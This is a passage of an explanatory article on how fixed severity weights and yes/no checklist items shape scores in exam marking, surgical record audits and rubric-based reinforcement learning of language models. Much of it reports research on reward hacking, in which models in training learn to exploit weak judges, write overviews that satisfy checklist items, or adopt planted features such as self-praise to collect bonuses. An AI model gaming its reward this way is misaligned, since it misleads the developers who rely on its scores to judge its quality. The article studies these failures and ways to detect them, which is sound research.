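# How fixed severity weights and yes/no error flags shape the behavior they reward

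## How a checklist score is computed and what it pays for

To compute a checklist score, someone first lists what a piece of work should contain and which errors it should avoid, and assigns points to each item. A marker then records yes or no for each item and adds up the points. Examiners use such scores to mark school papers, hospital doctors use them to audit patient records, and AI developers now use them to train language models. How accurately the score reflects the quality of the work matters most when something depends on the score. Governments in Victorian England paid schools partly by how many pupils passed set tests, and a language model in training shifts toward the kinds of answers that score higher.

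An *item* is one requirement or one error on the checklist (papers on language models often call it a "criterion"). A *presence item* gives points for containing something, and an *absence item* gives points for avoiding something. A *yes/no flag* records whether the work meets an item or commits an error, but not how well or how badly. A *fixed severity weight* is the number of points an item adds or subtracts, which the designer sets beforehand and which stays the same however large the error is. An *additive score* is the weighted sum of all the flags. *Gaming* means raising the score while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking.

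### Three checklists in use

The *A-level Biology 7402/1 Paper 1 Mark scheme* (2025) from AQA, an English exam board, includes a three-mark question on antibiotic resistance in hospitals. Examiners give one mark for saying that hospitals use antibiotics regularly or that resistant bacteria spread easily there, one for explaining that bacteria with the resistant allele (a variant of a gene) reproduce and pass it on, and one for concluding that the allele becomes more common. The second point is the mechanism of natural selection and the first is background, but each is worth one mark, so a pupil who omits either one gets two out of three.

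The Surgical Tool for Auditing Records (STAR) is a checklist for clinical audits, in which hospital staff check records against set standards. In *The STAR score*, Tuffaha, Amer and colleagues (2012) list 50 entries that any complete set of surgical notes should contain. The auditor reads 20 consecutive sets, deducts one point from 1,000 for each missing entry, and divides the result by ten to get a percentage. STAR replaced an older tool, CRABEL, which they thought leaned on procedural details such as the patient's name and hospital number and gave too little weight to content such as allergies. But STAR deducts one point for a missing allergy entry, the same as for a missing patient's name at the top of the page.

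The newest use of checklist scores is in training language models. Developers can reward a model for being right when a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, but a program can't check medical advice this way. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used checklists instead, for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. For each question, a language model wrote 7 to 20 items based on a reference answer and labeled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. In one version of the method, these labels stood for weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively. A second language model, the *judge*, decided whether an answer met each item, and the weighted total became the reward for the model in training. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* because they treat it as a rule for choosing answers, and they call the whole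 method *rubric-based reinforcement learning*, or rubric-based RL.

### The formula

For a checklist of m items, the additive score of an answer is:

score = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₘfₘ) ÷ W, clipped to the range 0 to 1

Here w is an item's weight and f is its flag, which equals 1 if the judge finds the item in the answer and 0 if not. W is the sum of the positive weights. An error such as "gives a wrong dose" has a negative weight, so a flag of 1 subtracts points. Clipping raises any total below 0 to 0. It never lowers a score, since no answer can earn more than W. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of how checklist rewards go wrong in medical training, treats this formula as the standard choice. Dividing by W makes scores comparable between a question with 7 items and one with 20.

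Other versions award points for avoiding errors. Gunjal and colleagues word their pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer without the error earns the points. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, keep the negative weights but credit an answer for every listed error it avoids, then divide by the sum of the weights' absolute values. An empty answer then scores above zero, because it contains no errors. Swapping "subtract if present" for "add if absent" raises every answer's total by the same number of points, so all these versions rank the answers to a given question in the same order, except where clipping has tied the lowest-scoring answers.

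The weighted sum also works with scores that aren't yes or no. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the general reward as weight times an item score of any kind, and describe yes/no checklists as easy to add up but coarse.

### How training uses the score

Reinforcement learning needs a rule for turning scores into changes in the model. The usual one is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which appears more often than any other training algorithm in Shan and Shao's overview of methods. For each prompt, the policy writes several answers: 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, 8 in those of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. After the judge scores them, the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The result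 is the answer's *advantage*, which is positive for an answer above the group's average and negative for one below it (*OR Else*, 2026). The algorithm then makes the words of above-average answers a little more likely and the words of below-average answers a little less likely, with limits on how far one update can go. Older methods trained a second model to predict the expected score, and GRPO saves a good deal of computing by using the group's average instead.

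Only score differences within the group therefore affect training. If all 16 answers meet an item, it adds the same amount to every score, and the algorithm removes that amount when it subtracts the average. If all 16 miss the item, the policy learns nothing from it, even if it carries half the points on the list.

### A worked example

In this invented case, a parent tells a chatbot that a two-month-old baby has a fever. A fever at that age can mean a serious infection, so the checklist's designer gives the largest weight to advising urgent care. The table shows three possible answers.

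| Item | Weight | Short answer | Long answer, no urgent care | Full answer, wrong dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek urgent care now | 5 | yes | no | yes |
| Take the temperature correctly | 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Keep offering feeds | 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Signs of dehydration | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Light clothing | 2 | no | yes | yes |
| Follow-up | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Wrong drug dose | −4 | no | no | yes |
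| **Points out of 14** | | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| **Score** | | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

A doctor would very likely prefer the short answer, which gets the child seen and does no harm, but it ranks last. The full answer ranks first, and it scores 0.71 whether the dose is 10 percent too high or ten times too high.

Suppose a policy being trained with GRPO samples the short answer, the long answer without urgent care, and two full answers, one with the 10 percent overdose and one with the tenfold overdose. They earn 7, 9, 10 and 10 points, an average of 9. The short answer gets an advantage of about −1.6, the one without urgent care gets 0, and each answer with an overdose gets about +0.8. Training makes the short answer less likely and reinforces the answer with the tenfold overdose as strongly as the one with the 10 percent overdose.

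### A fixed price for every item

Each item moves the score by its weight divided by W, regardless of how hard it is to satisfy. Urgent care is worth 5/14, or 0.36, and light clothing 2/14, or 0.14. Advice about light clothing suits almost any feverish child, so a model can give it without using the details of this case. To recommend urgent care in the right cases, the model has to identify that the baby is two months old and connect that age to the urgency.

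Suppose a policy mentions clothing in one answer out of ten and recommends urgent care in half of them. If it learns to mention clothing every time, its average score on this prompt rises by 0.9 × 0.14, or about 0.13. To gain as much from urgent care, it would have to raise its success rate from 50 to 86 percent. Unless that improvement is nearly as easy to learn, the reward favors mentioning clothing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes this argument in general form. If pᵢ is the probability that the policy satisfies item i, the expected reward (leaving clipping aside) is the sum of wᵢpᵢ divided by W, so an extra percentage point of success on an item always adds the same amount, however hard it was to achieve. The paper notes that this argument is about what the reward favors and doesn't prove where training will end up, but its experiments do find medical models drifting in the direction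 the reward favors.

The designer can raise the weight of a hard item, but a weight normally expresses how much the item matters, not how difficult it is. In real checklists, weights often reflect neither well. One training prompt in the same study comes from a user who has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its checklist has 32 items worth a total of 233 points. A response earns 10 points for listing concrete urgent warning signs and 8 for stating that the pains follow a car accident, which the user has just said.

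GRPO strengthens this effect because it learns from score differences between answers sampled for the same prompt. The easy items create those differences, since some answers meet them and others miss them. When the policy almost never satisfies a hard item, every answer in most groups misses it, so the item adds no difference to learn from.

### Compensation

Because the score is a sum, an answer can make up for missing an important item by meeting easier ones, which is what *compensation* means here. In the fever case, the long answer loses 5 points for leaving out urgent care but gains 5 for advice on temperature, feeds and follow-up. It also covers clothing, so it scores 2 points more than the short answer.

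The weights that Gunjal and colleagues used work the same way, so one Important item and one Optional item (0.7 + 0.3) count as much as one Essential item. In the car accident checklist, an answer that omits the warning signs but meets every other item scores 223/233, or 0.96. A set of surgical notes with no record of allergies can score 98 percent on STAR.

Larger weights reduce compensation, but only a very large weight ends it. Leaving the dose aside, the urgent-care item would have to weigh more than all the other positive items together for every answer with urgent care to outscore every answer without it. In the fever case, that means more than 9 points, and the designer chose 5. Only one item per list can be weighted this way, since two items cannot each outweigh everything else.

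### No extra cost for a larger error

An error flag subtracts the same weight however large the error is. In the fever case, an overdose loses 4 points whether the dose is 10 percent too high or ten times too high, so a policy that is going to get the dose wrong gains nothing by getting it less wrong. It can recover those points only by avoiding the flag, either by giving the correct dose or by mentioning no dose at all. A full answer that never mentions medicine scores 14/14.

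Clipping can make the error cheaper still. An answer that offers only light clothing and a wrong dose has 2 − 4 = −2 points, which the formula turns into 0. The dose error has cost this answer 2 points instead of 4. An answer with nothing right in it can add a wrong dose for free. (The version that Mahmoud and colleagues use never falls below zero and so has no need of clipping. There the error always costs its full weight.)

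Exam marking offers a close parallel to the invented dose. A four-mark calculation in AQA's *GCSE Biology 8461/1H Paper 1 Higher Tier Mark scheme* (2023) has the answer 1,440 milligrams. One mark is for multiplying by 1,000 to convert to milligrams, but examiners may still give the mark for the final answer to a pupil whose conversion factor is wrong by a multiple of 10. A pupil who ends up with 144 milligrams and one who ends up with 14.4 both lose a single mark. The rule is reasonable in an exam, because the question tests whether pupils know the steps and nobody will take the dose. Similarly, AQA's *Marking and improving student outcomes in AO2-focused questions* (2019), a booklet on how science mark schemes work, tells examiners to penalize an error in a structured question "once only", so that pupils can still earn marks for the steps after an early mistake.

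Under STAR, two illegible words make an entry in the notes illegible, and the rest of the entry can then be a scrawl without any further deduction. Some audits use graded deductions instead. *Evaluation of Record Keeping in Exodontia Department of Punjab Dental Hospital, Lahore*, which examined 143 student records of tooth extractions, used a modified CRABEL score that starts at 100 and deducts 10 points for a missing component but only 5 for one that is present but partly illegible.

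### Where score and quality can part

A poor answer can get a high score because the judge's verdicts are wrong, because the list of items is incomplete, or because of how the score combines the items. Distinguishing these causes matters because their remedies differ.

Suppose the chatbot tells the parent that a doctor may be able to help, and the judge marks "seek urgent care now" as met. The checklist item is sound, but the verdict is wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues call this verifier failure. To measure it, they have a panel of three stronger judges, each from a different model family, score the same answers. The prompts, checklist items and weights also stay the same, so any difference between the panel's score and the original judge's comes from the verdicts.

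Even a perfect judge can only score the items on the checklist. The fever list has no item for where in the answer the urgent-care advice should appear, so a chatbot can put it at the very end, after a long passage on thermometers that a frightened parent may never finish, and still get the 5 points. It would also lose nothing for recommending a harmful home remedy, because the only error on the list is a wrong drug dose. Mahmoud and colleagues look for such flaws by asking strong judges to compare answers twice, once with the checklist in view and once without it. If the preference reverses, something is wrong with the rubric's design.

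That test cannot show whether the problem comes from the checklist or from adding up the points. In the fever case, the long answer outscores the short one 9 to 7 even though every verdict is correct and the most important item is on the list with the largest weight, so the addition alone produces that result. To isolate this cause, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* keeps the judge and the wording of the items fixed and changes only how the verdicts become a reward.

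The boundary between these two kinds of fault is not perfectly sharp. The tenfold overdose looks like a fault in how the items are combined, because a yes/no flag doesn't record the size of the error, so that information is lost before the scores are added. But a designer could also treat it as a gap in the list and write separate items for a slightly wrong dose and a dangerous one.

Designers who worry about these failures have several options, and exam marking already uses some of them. One is to keep the fixed weights and yes/no items but use a better judge and a fuller list of errors, so that more errors are penalized. AQA does something like this when a question asks for a set number of responses and a pupil gives extra ones. Each wrong response cancels a right one, so a pupil who is asked for two magnetic materials and answers iron, steel and tin gets one mark, not two.

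Designers can also change how items are combined. A *joint requirement* is a group of items that earns credit only if the answer meets all of them. AQA's mark schemes print "and" in bold when a single mark requires both parts of an answer. A *graded score* has at least three levels and records how far the work meets an item or how serious an error is, as the dental audit does with its half deduction. A *whole-work rating* is one judgment of overall quality, made with or without a checklist in view. For longer exam questions, AQA asks examiners to pick the level description that best fits the whole response, and in one version of the method of Gunjal and colleagues, the judge reads the entire checklist and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. Designers can also keep the arithmetic the same and change the items from time to time, or hide some of them, so that whoever is being scored cannot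 settle on the easiest ones.

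## The case for fixed weights and yes/no items

The usual alternative to a checklist is to ask a judge to rate an answer from 1 to 10. In the fever case, one judge might give the short answer an 8 because it gets the baby seen, and another might give it a 4 because it leaves out everything else. The scores alone don't show either judge's reasons, so nobody can easily dispute them or learn from them. Most readers will agree on a much narrower question, such as "Does the answer say to seek urgent care now?" Anyone who disagrees can point to a sentence, and after a "no," the writer knows what to add.

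Defenders of checklists also want the weights fixed. A judge who gives a single number has to weigh a missing warning against good advice on feeding, and may weigh them differently in the next answer. If the designer sets the weights in advance, they make that decision once, and others can see it and object to it.

### How well markers agree

According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of checklist methods for language models, yes/no checks remove the source of ambiguity in graded scales. There is decent evidence for a weaker version of this claim. For *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), two of its authors marked 664 items on answers a model wrote during training, and their verdicts matched the judge's on 89.3 percent of the items. Cohen's kappa was 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

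In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared yes/no marks with three-level marks. They wrote 2,593 items for 101 research tasks and had people and language models mark each item as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Agreement between people and models (macro F1, where 1 is perfect) was only 0.53 to 0.57. Counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" raised it to between 0.72 and 0.76. Some of that increase arises because two options leave fewer ways to disagree than three. But the simpler marks also lost little, as the three AI research tools tested ranked in the same order either way.

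Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, found a similar gap on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. Their judge matched the reference label 87 percent of the time on one yes/no item, factual accuracy, and 38 to 58 percent of the time on four graded items, where it was usually within one step of the right level. They warn against drawing a general rule from a single yes/no item, and other results support this warning. In *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how chatbots use stored memories, a five-point scale gave the best exact agreement among judges of the scale lengths tried. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), panels of models using a 0 to 5 scale were almost perfectly consistent when rating how similar two sentences are (0.97), but much less so when rating summaries (0.57). Since the scale was the same, the difference must come from what the models had to judge,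 so markers will still disagree on a yes/no item about something hard to judge.

### HealthBench

HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical chatbots, shows the appeal and the limits of yes/no items. It contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 items written by physicians, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model marks each item as met or not met, and the points add up as in the formula above.

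Of the 262 physicians who worked on HealthBench, some marked sample answers against 34 items that recur across many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 of these verdicts in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Physicians who marked the same item on the same answer disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. They marked items as met 77 percent of the time. Two people marking at random at that rate would agree in about 65 percent of cases, so the actual agreement rate of 77.5 percent is only modestly better than chance.

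The sources of physicians' disagreement offer some support for yes/no items. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, while 82 percent was specific to the particular case. Physicians split mainly over borderline answers, though this link is partly built in because the study measures an answer's quality by the same verdicts. A yes/no item forces a choice on a borderline answer, and physicians drew the line in different places. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of a split, while real medical uncertainty made no difference, so clearer test cases might help a little. GPT-4.1, the judge model that HealthBench's developers tested, agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other.

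### Checking the marks and finding the fault

When a judge considers one item at a time, a good impression of the writing is less likely to raise the mark for accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch give this as one reason for separate items. Another is that researchers can measure how reliable each item is and rewrite the bad ones. Rao and Callison-Burch's software also makes the judge give a reason for every verdict, though they caution that a model's stated reason may be a rationalization.

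One of Rao and Callison-Burch's tests shows how open to inspection such marking can be. It uses 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions, which teaching assistants had marked on 27 yes/no items. The data did not include the weights, so the researchers estimated them from the verdicts and the final scores. The estimates were close to whole numbers, and on three of the four questions they explained at least 98.5 percent of the variation in scores. The assistants had evidently used fixed weights, which an outsider could reconstruct. A student who lost two points could find out which item was responsible.

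The same breakdown helps a developer decide what to fix. The best system that Sharma and colleagues tested met 67.7 percent of its weighted items, but that figure alone doesn't identify the causes of failure. The item verdicts show that about half of all failures came from overlooking unstated requirements or failing to connect information from different sources.

Checklists are easy to apply, but writing them can take a lot of work. *ResearchRubrics* took more than 2,800 hours of human work, or about an hour per item. Developers who want lists for tens of thousands of training prompts therefore use a language model to write them.

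### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues did this for the medical and scientific questions described above. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained the same model on direct ratings, where the judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 without a checklist. The best checklist method achieved relative gains over direct ratings of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

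In that best method, the judge gave a single rating with the whole labeled list in view, instead of using a fixed weighted sum. The version with yes/no verdicts and fixed weights also beat the untrained model but did less well overall. The researchers write that fixed sums "offer more control but can be brittle", and that the weights are hard to tune, although the result is easier to interpret. Their main result is therefore better evidence for writing a list than for adding up its items.

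The HealthBench gain should also be discounted somewhat. HealthBench is itself a weighted yes/no checklist, so it may favor a model trained on checklists, and GPT-4o-mini judged the responses in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond is scored against an answer key, which avoids both problems, but the gain there was much smaller.

A further experiment helps separate the effect of the list from that of the expert answer behind it. The researchers trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

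| What the judge had in view | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A checklist written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A checklist written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone brought most of the improvement, and turning it into a checklist added about four points. The model-written lists did as well as the physicians' lists, which helps anyone who doesn't have an hour for each item. But the items have to fit the question. In the main experiments, a generic list used to check whether every answer was correct, complete, concise and helpful did worse than lists written for each question.

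Checklists also helped weaker judges. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the trained model scored 22.0 percent under direct ratings and 26.7 percent when the judge had a checklist. The gain was smaller with GPT-4o-mini, from 25.3 to 27.9 percent, and there was almost none with a 14-billion-parameter judge. Defenders would expect small judges to gain most, since a judge with a checklist does not have to determine what a good answer needs.

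### Checklists without yes/no marks

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a model write checklists for 130,000 real user requests. Each item is a yes/no question with an importance weight from 0 to 100, but the judge answers it with a number on the same scale. Because single answers are noisy, the method averages 25 of them for each item. If a program can check the item, such as whether a text contains three commas, the method includes the program's result in the average.

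The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favor the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The model improved on all five benchmarks, which no other method in the comparison achieved. The fairest comparison is with training that used the same judge and the same 25 numbers but no checklist. On InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, the model scored 78.1 before training, 84.1 after training with checklists and 76.1 after training without them. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, a specially trained reward model did clearly better than checklists.

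In early runs, the model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself, which apparently satisfied many items. Viswanathan and colleagues added an item to every list on whether the answer directly addressed the request and suited its context, and gave it the maximum weight of 100. Defenders can fairly say that the problem was easy to name and address once the researchers had noticed it.

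### Whether the exact weights matter

Gunjal and colleagues chose their four weights by hand. In a smaller experiment, the trained model scored 38.8 percent on HealthBench without the importance labels and 37.2 percent with them, so the labels had no visible benefit. An old result in psychology may explain why.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked how best to predict an outcome from several measures, such as a graduate student's later ratings from test scores, college grades and the college's selectivity. People can combine the measures in their heads, a statistician can fit weights to past cases, or anyone can put the measures on a common scale and add them with equal weights. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, with the fitted weights tested on cases that were not used to fit them.

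| Outcome predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time and the fitted weights in three comparisons out of four, although the two rows on grades concern the same students. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, and they need some 15 to 20 cases per measure before they do better than equal weights. Even perfect weights would add little, because different weightings tend to rank cases alike. If X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", meaning that predictions hardly change when the weights are close to the best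 ones.

Dawes also supports using a formula to combine a judge's observations. In one study he describes, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula based on the features they had recorded did. Dawes argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In most of the studies he reviews, even a formula that imitated a judge's own weights did better than the judge, because it applied them consistently.

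His results assume measures that point in a known direction and share a common scale. Raw yes/no flags don't share one. A flag varies most when about half the answers meet the item, and its standard deviation is then more than three times that of an item only 2 percent meet. Equal points therefore don't give items equal influence.

The main objection to using Dawes here is that the inputs in his examples, such as grades and biopsies, were already on file, so nobody could change them to suit the formula. Dawes defends college grades as a record of three and a half years of behavior, which is hard to fake. A policy in training, by contrast, can rewrite its answer at every step, and some items are far easier to satisfy than others. Because of the flat maximum, two weightings rank the same answers in nearly the same way, but they may still lead a policy to write very different answers.

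The choice of weights also matters more when items are negatively correlated, as when completeness conflicts with brevity. If X and Y are uncorrelated, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is 0.80. It drops to 0.50 if X and Y correlate at −0.5, and to zero at −0.8. Dawes notes that selection produces such negative correlations. Among students admitted on a total score, those with weaker grades tend to have stronger test results, because otherwise they would not have got in. Training also favors answers with high totals, so it may produce the negative correlations that make weights matter most.

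Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, tested weights first for ranking existing answers and then for training. They start from a case where equal weights let a wrong answer about the capital of France outscore a right one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. To set better weights, they ask a language model which item matters more in every pair on the list, presenting each pair in both orders. If its answers are too inconsistent across pairs, they have it reconsider. A standard matrix calculation then turns the comparisons into weights, which stay fixed for every answer to that prompt.

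For choosing the better of two existing answers, these weights were only 1.6 to 5.8 percent more accurate than equal weights in relative terms, much as Dawes would predict. The difference was generally larger after GRPO training with yes/no items. The table shows how often each model's answers beat reference answers on AlpacaEval, corrected for length.

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | Importance weights |
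|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16.71% | 19.07% | 23.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 30.08% | 33.83% | 37.66% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.14% | 43.70% | 46.39% |

Importance weights raised the 3B model's win rate by 40.87 percent over the untrained model, while equal weights raised it by 14.12 percent. These percentages are large partly because the untrained model's win rate was low. The win rate with importance weights was 23 percent higher than with equal weights for the 3B model, 11 percent higher for the 7B and 6 percent higher for Qwen3-4B.

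So the objection to Dawes holds, and equal weights are a poorer default for training than for prediction. But part of his finding still holds, because a designer seems to need the right order of importance more than exact numbers. In the ranking tests, Yang and colleagues varied how much more an important item counted than a lesser one, and raising the ratio above 2 made little difference. Getting the order of importance from pairwise comparisons takes 380 questions to the model for a 20-item list, before any answer is scored.

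Even with equal weights, training improved all three models on every benchmark in the study. Those benchmarks don't use the training checklists, so the gains can't come only from learning to satisfy the lists. The study did not test whether better weights would correct a policy that had already learned to exploit its checklist.

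## The case for better checking and a fuller list of errors

The simplest response to gaming is to keep the formula and improve what goes into it. On this view, fixed weights and yes/no items are sound, but judges give credit too easily, and lists leave out most of what an answer should avoid.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues tested both halves of this view. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own checklist. They ran the training twice in each subject and changed only the judge, using GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run, as the strong one. Every 25 training steps, a reference panel of three models that were then at the frontier (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the trained model's answers to 300 test prompts per subject. The panel's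 scores did not affect the reward. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical items and 76 percent of science items, while the strong judge agreed on 92 percent in both subjects.

A rising training score can mean that the answers are improving or that the policy is learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. To tell these apart, the researchers look only at new credits, meaning items that the training judge marks as met now but marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the share of them, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

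exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits items worth 20 points and the panel unanimously rejects 8 points' worth, the rate is 40 percent.

| Subject | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

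By the end of medical training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly credited weight was for things that no panel member could find in the answers. The weak judge's score kept climbing, but the panel's score for the same answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. HealthBench scores also rose, from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450. With the strong judge, HealthBench scores reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters were just as prone to exploit the weak judge.

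The rise in the exploitation rate is better evidence than its level. When a model writes a new answer, some items flip from unmet to met by chance, and a one-off "met" is more likely to be a judge's mistake than one that recurs, so even a policy that learned nothing would probably have a rate above zero. The panel also makes mistakes. When the researchers compared the judges with human experts, the panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 (macro-F1), the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 75 to 76. The panel was therefore no closer to the experts than the strong judge was, and part of the strong judge's 15 to 28 percent rate may be disagreement between equally good judges.

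That comparison with experts also shows why training needs better judges than testing does. The weak judge was only about five points worse than the strong one on a fixed set of answers, but it gave about seven times as many wrong credits during training, because GRPO reinforces answers that benefit from the judge's mistakes.

A three-model panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the checklist in the policy's instructions, had it write answers, and compared how probable the policy found those answers with and without the checklist. The difference shrinks as the policy comes to write as if it had seen the checklist. In every run, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. The weak judge's score could not be used this way because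 it was still at or near its highest when training ended.

In the same procedure, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical prompts when its instructions included the checklist. That is about twice the best score achieved by training with the weak judge. The model could already write most of what the checklist items required and mainly lacked a list of things to mention.

### How judges give false credit

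Across the four runs, the researchers collected 53,447 wrong credits and had a language model describe what went wrong in each. Three kinds of error recur, and the table illustrates them with invented examples about the baby with a fever.

| Judge's error | Share of wrong credits | Item | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of an item | 36.0% | Recommends urgent care and explains why the baby's age matters | Recommends urgent care but never mentions age |
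| Treats an implied point as stated | 34.6% | States that the baby may have a serious infection | Recommends urgent care, from which the judge infers a concern about infection |
| Accepts a loose match | 29.4% | States that a fever of 38°C or more at this age needs urgent assessment | Remarks that high fevers can be dangerous in children |

Clearer instructions may not help much. The judges were already instructed to mark an item as unmet if any part of it was missing, but their most common error was still to mark such items as met. The strong judge made fewer errors, but the mix of errors was almost the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. A designer could split "recommends urgent care and explains why" into two items, which would remove the most common error. But an answer that recommends urgent care without explaining why would then earn part of the points, which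 is only right if the advice is useful without the explanation.

Letting a program do part of the checking can also reduce false credit. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model that answers questions about images. When a rubric item has a single correct value, such as a time or a number, a language model copies the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model sees neither the correct value nor the image, so it cannot fill in what the answer left out.

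The researchers tested this setup on 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 deliberately bad ones. On ordinary answers, accuracy was about the same with the program (95.0 percent) as without it (95.3 percent). The program cut false credit from 15.1 to 11.5 percent on answers that worked through a problem but never gave a final answer, and from 21.2 to 18.0 percent on answers written to fool the judge. Letting the language model see the correct value raised that last figure to 22.4 percent. A developer who tested judges only on ordinary answers would have missed these differences. Still, an 18 percent rate of false credit gives a policy many chances to exploit the judge, and many items, such as whether an answer explains a risk clearly, have no single value for a program to compare.

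### Planting a flaw in the judge

Real judges have many flaws at once, so researchers can rarely tell which one a policy is exploiting or when the exploitation began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by planting a known flaw. In their setup, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against its checklist as usual. Another checks only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 if the feature is present. The policy trains on the total, but the researchers can track the two scores separately.

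They date the start of gaming to the first step at which the bonus has created a clear gap between the two scores and the feature is common among the highest-scoring answers. The thresholds for both conditions are a matter of choice, so they try 12 pairs and use the most frequent result. They planted four features in each of two datasets, HealthBench and a set of instruction-following tasks called VerInstruct, and the policy (Qwen3-4B) learned to exploit the flaw in six of the eight runs.

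| Dataset | Feature that earns the bonus | Odds ratio before gaming | Gaming starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | A particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature is in good and poor answers from the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means it is equally common in both, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in poor answers. Within each dataset, gaming started later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers that contain it, so a feature more common in poor answers has to spread while training favors answers that are less likely to contain it.

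Six runs with one small model are weak evidence for a general rule, but they show that a short trial run can miss a serious flaw. A developer who stopped at step 400 would have seen no sign of the self-praise, the flaw that did the most damage. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted flaw, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. A bonus of 0.5 is large, but the lower-ratio features also took longer to spread when the researchers changed it to 0.3 or 1.0.

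### What a better judge does not fix

Mahmoud and colleagues then asked whether the model trained with the strong judge had actually improved. The panel compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 medical prompts. With the checklist in view, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4 percent. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the checklist:

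| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

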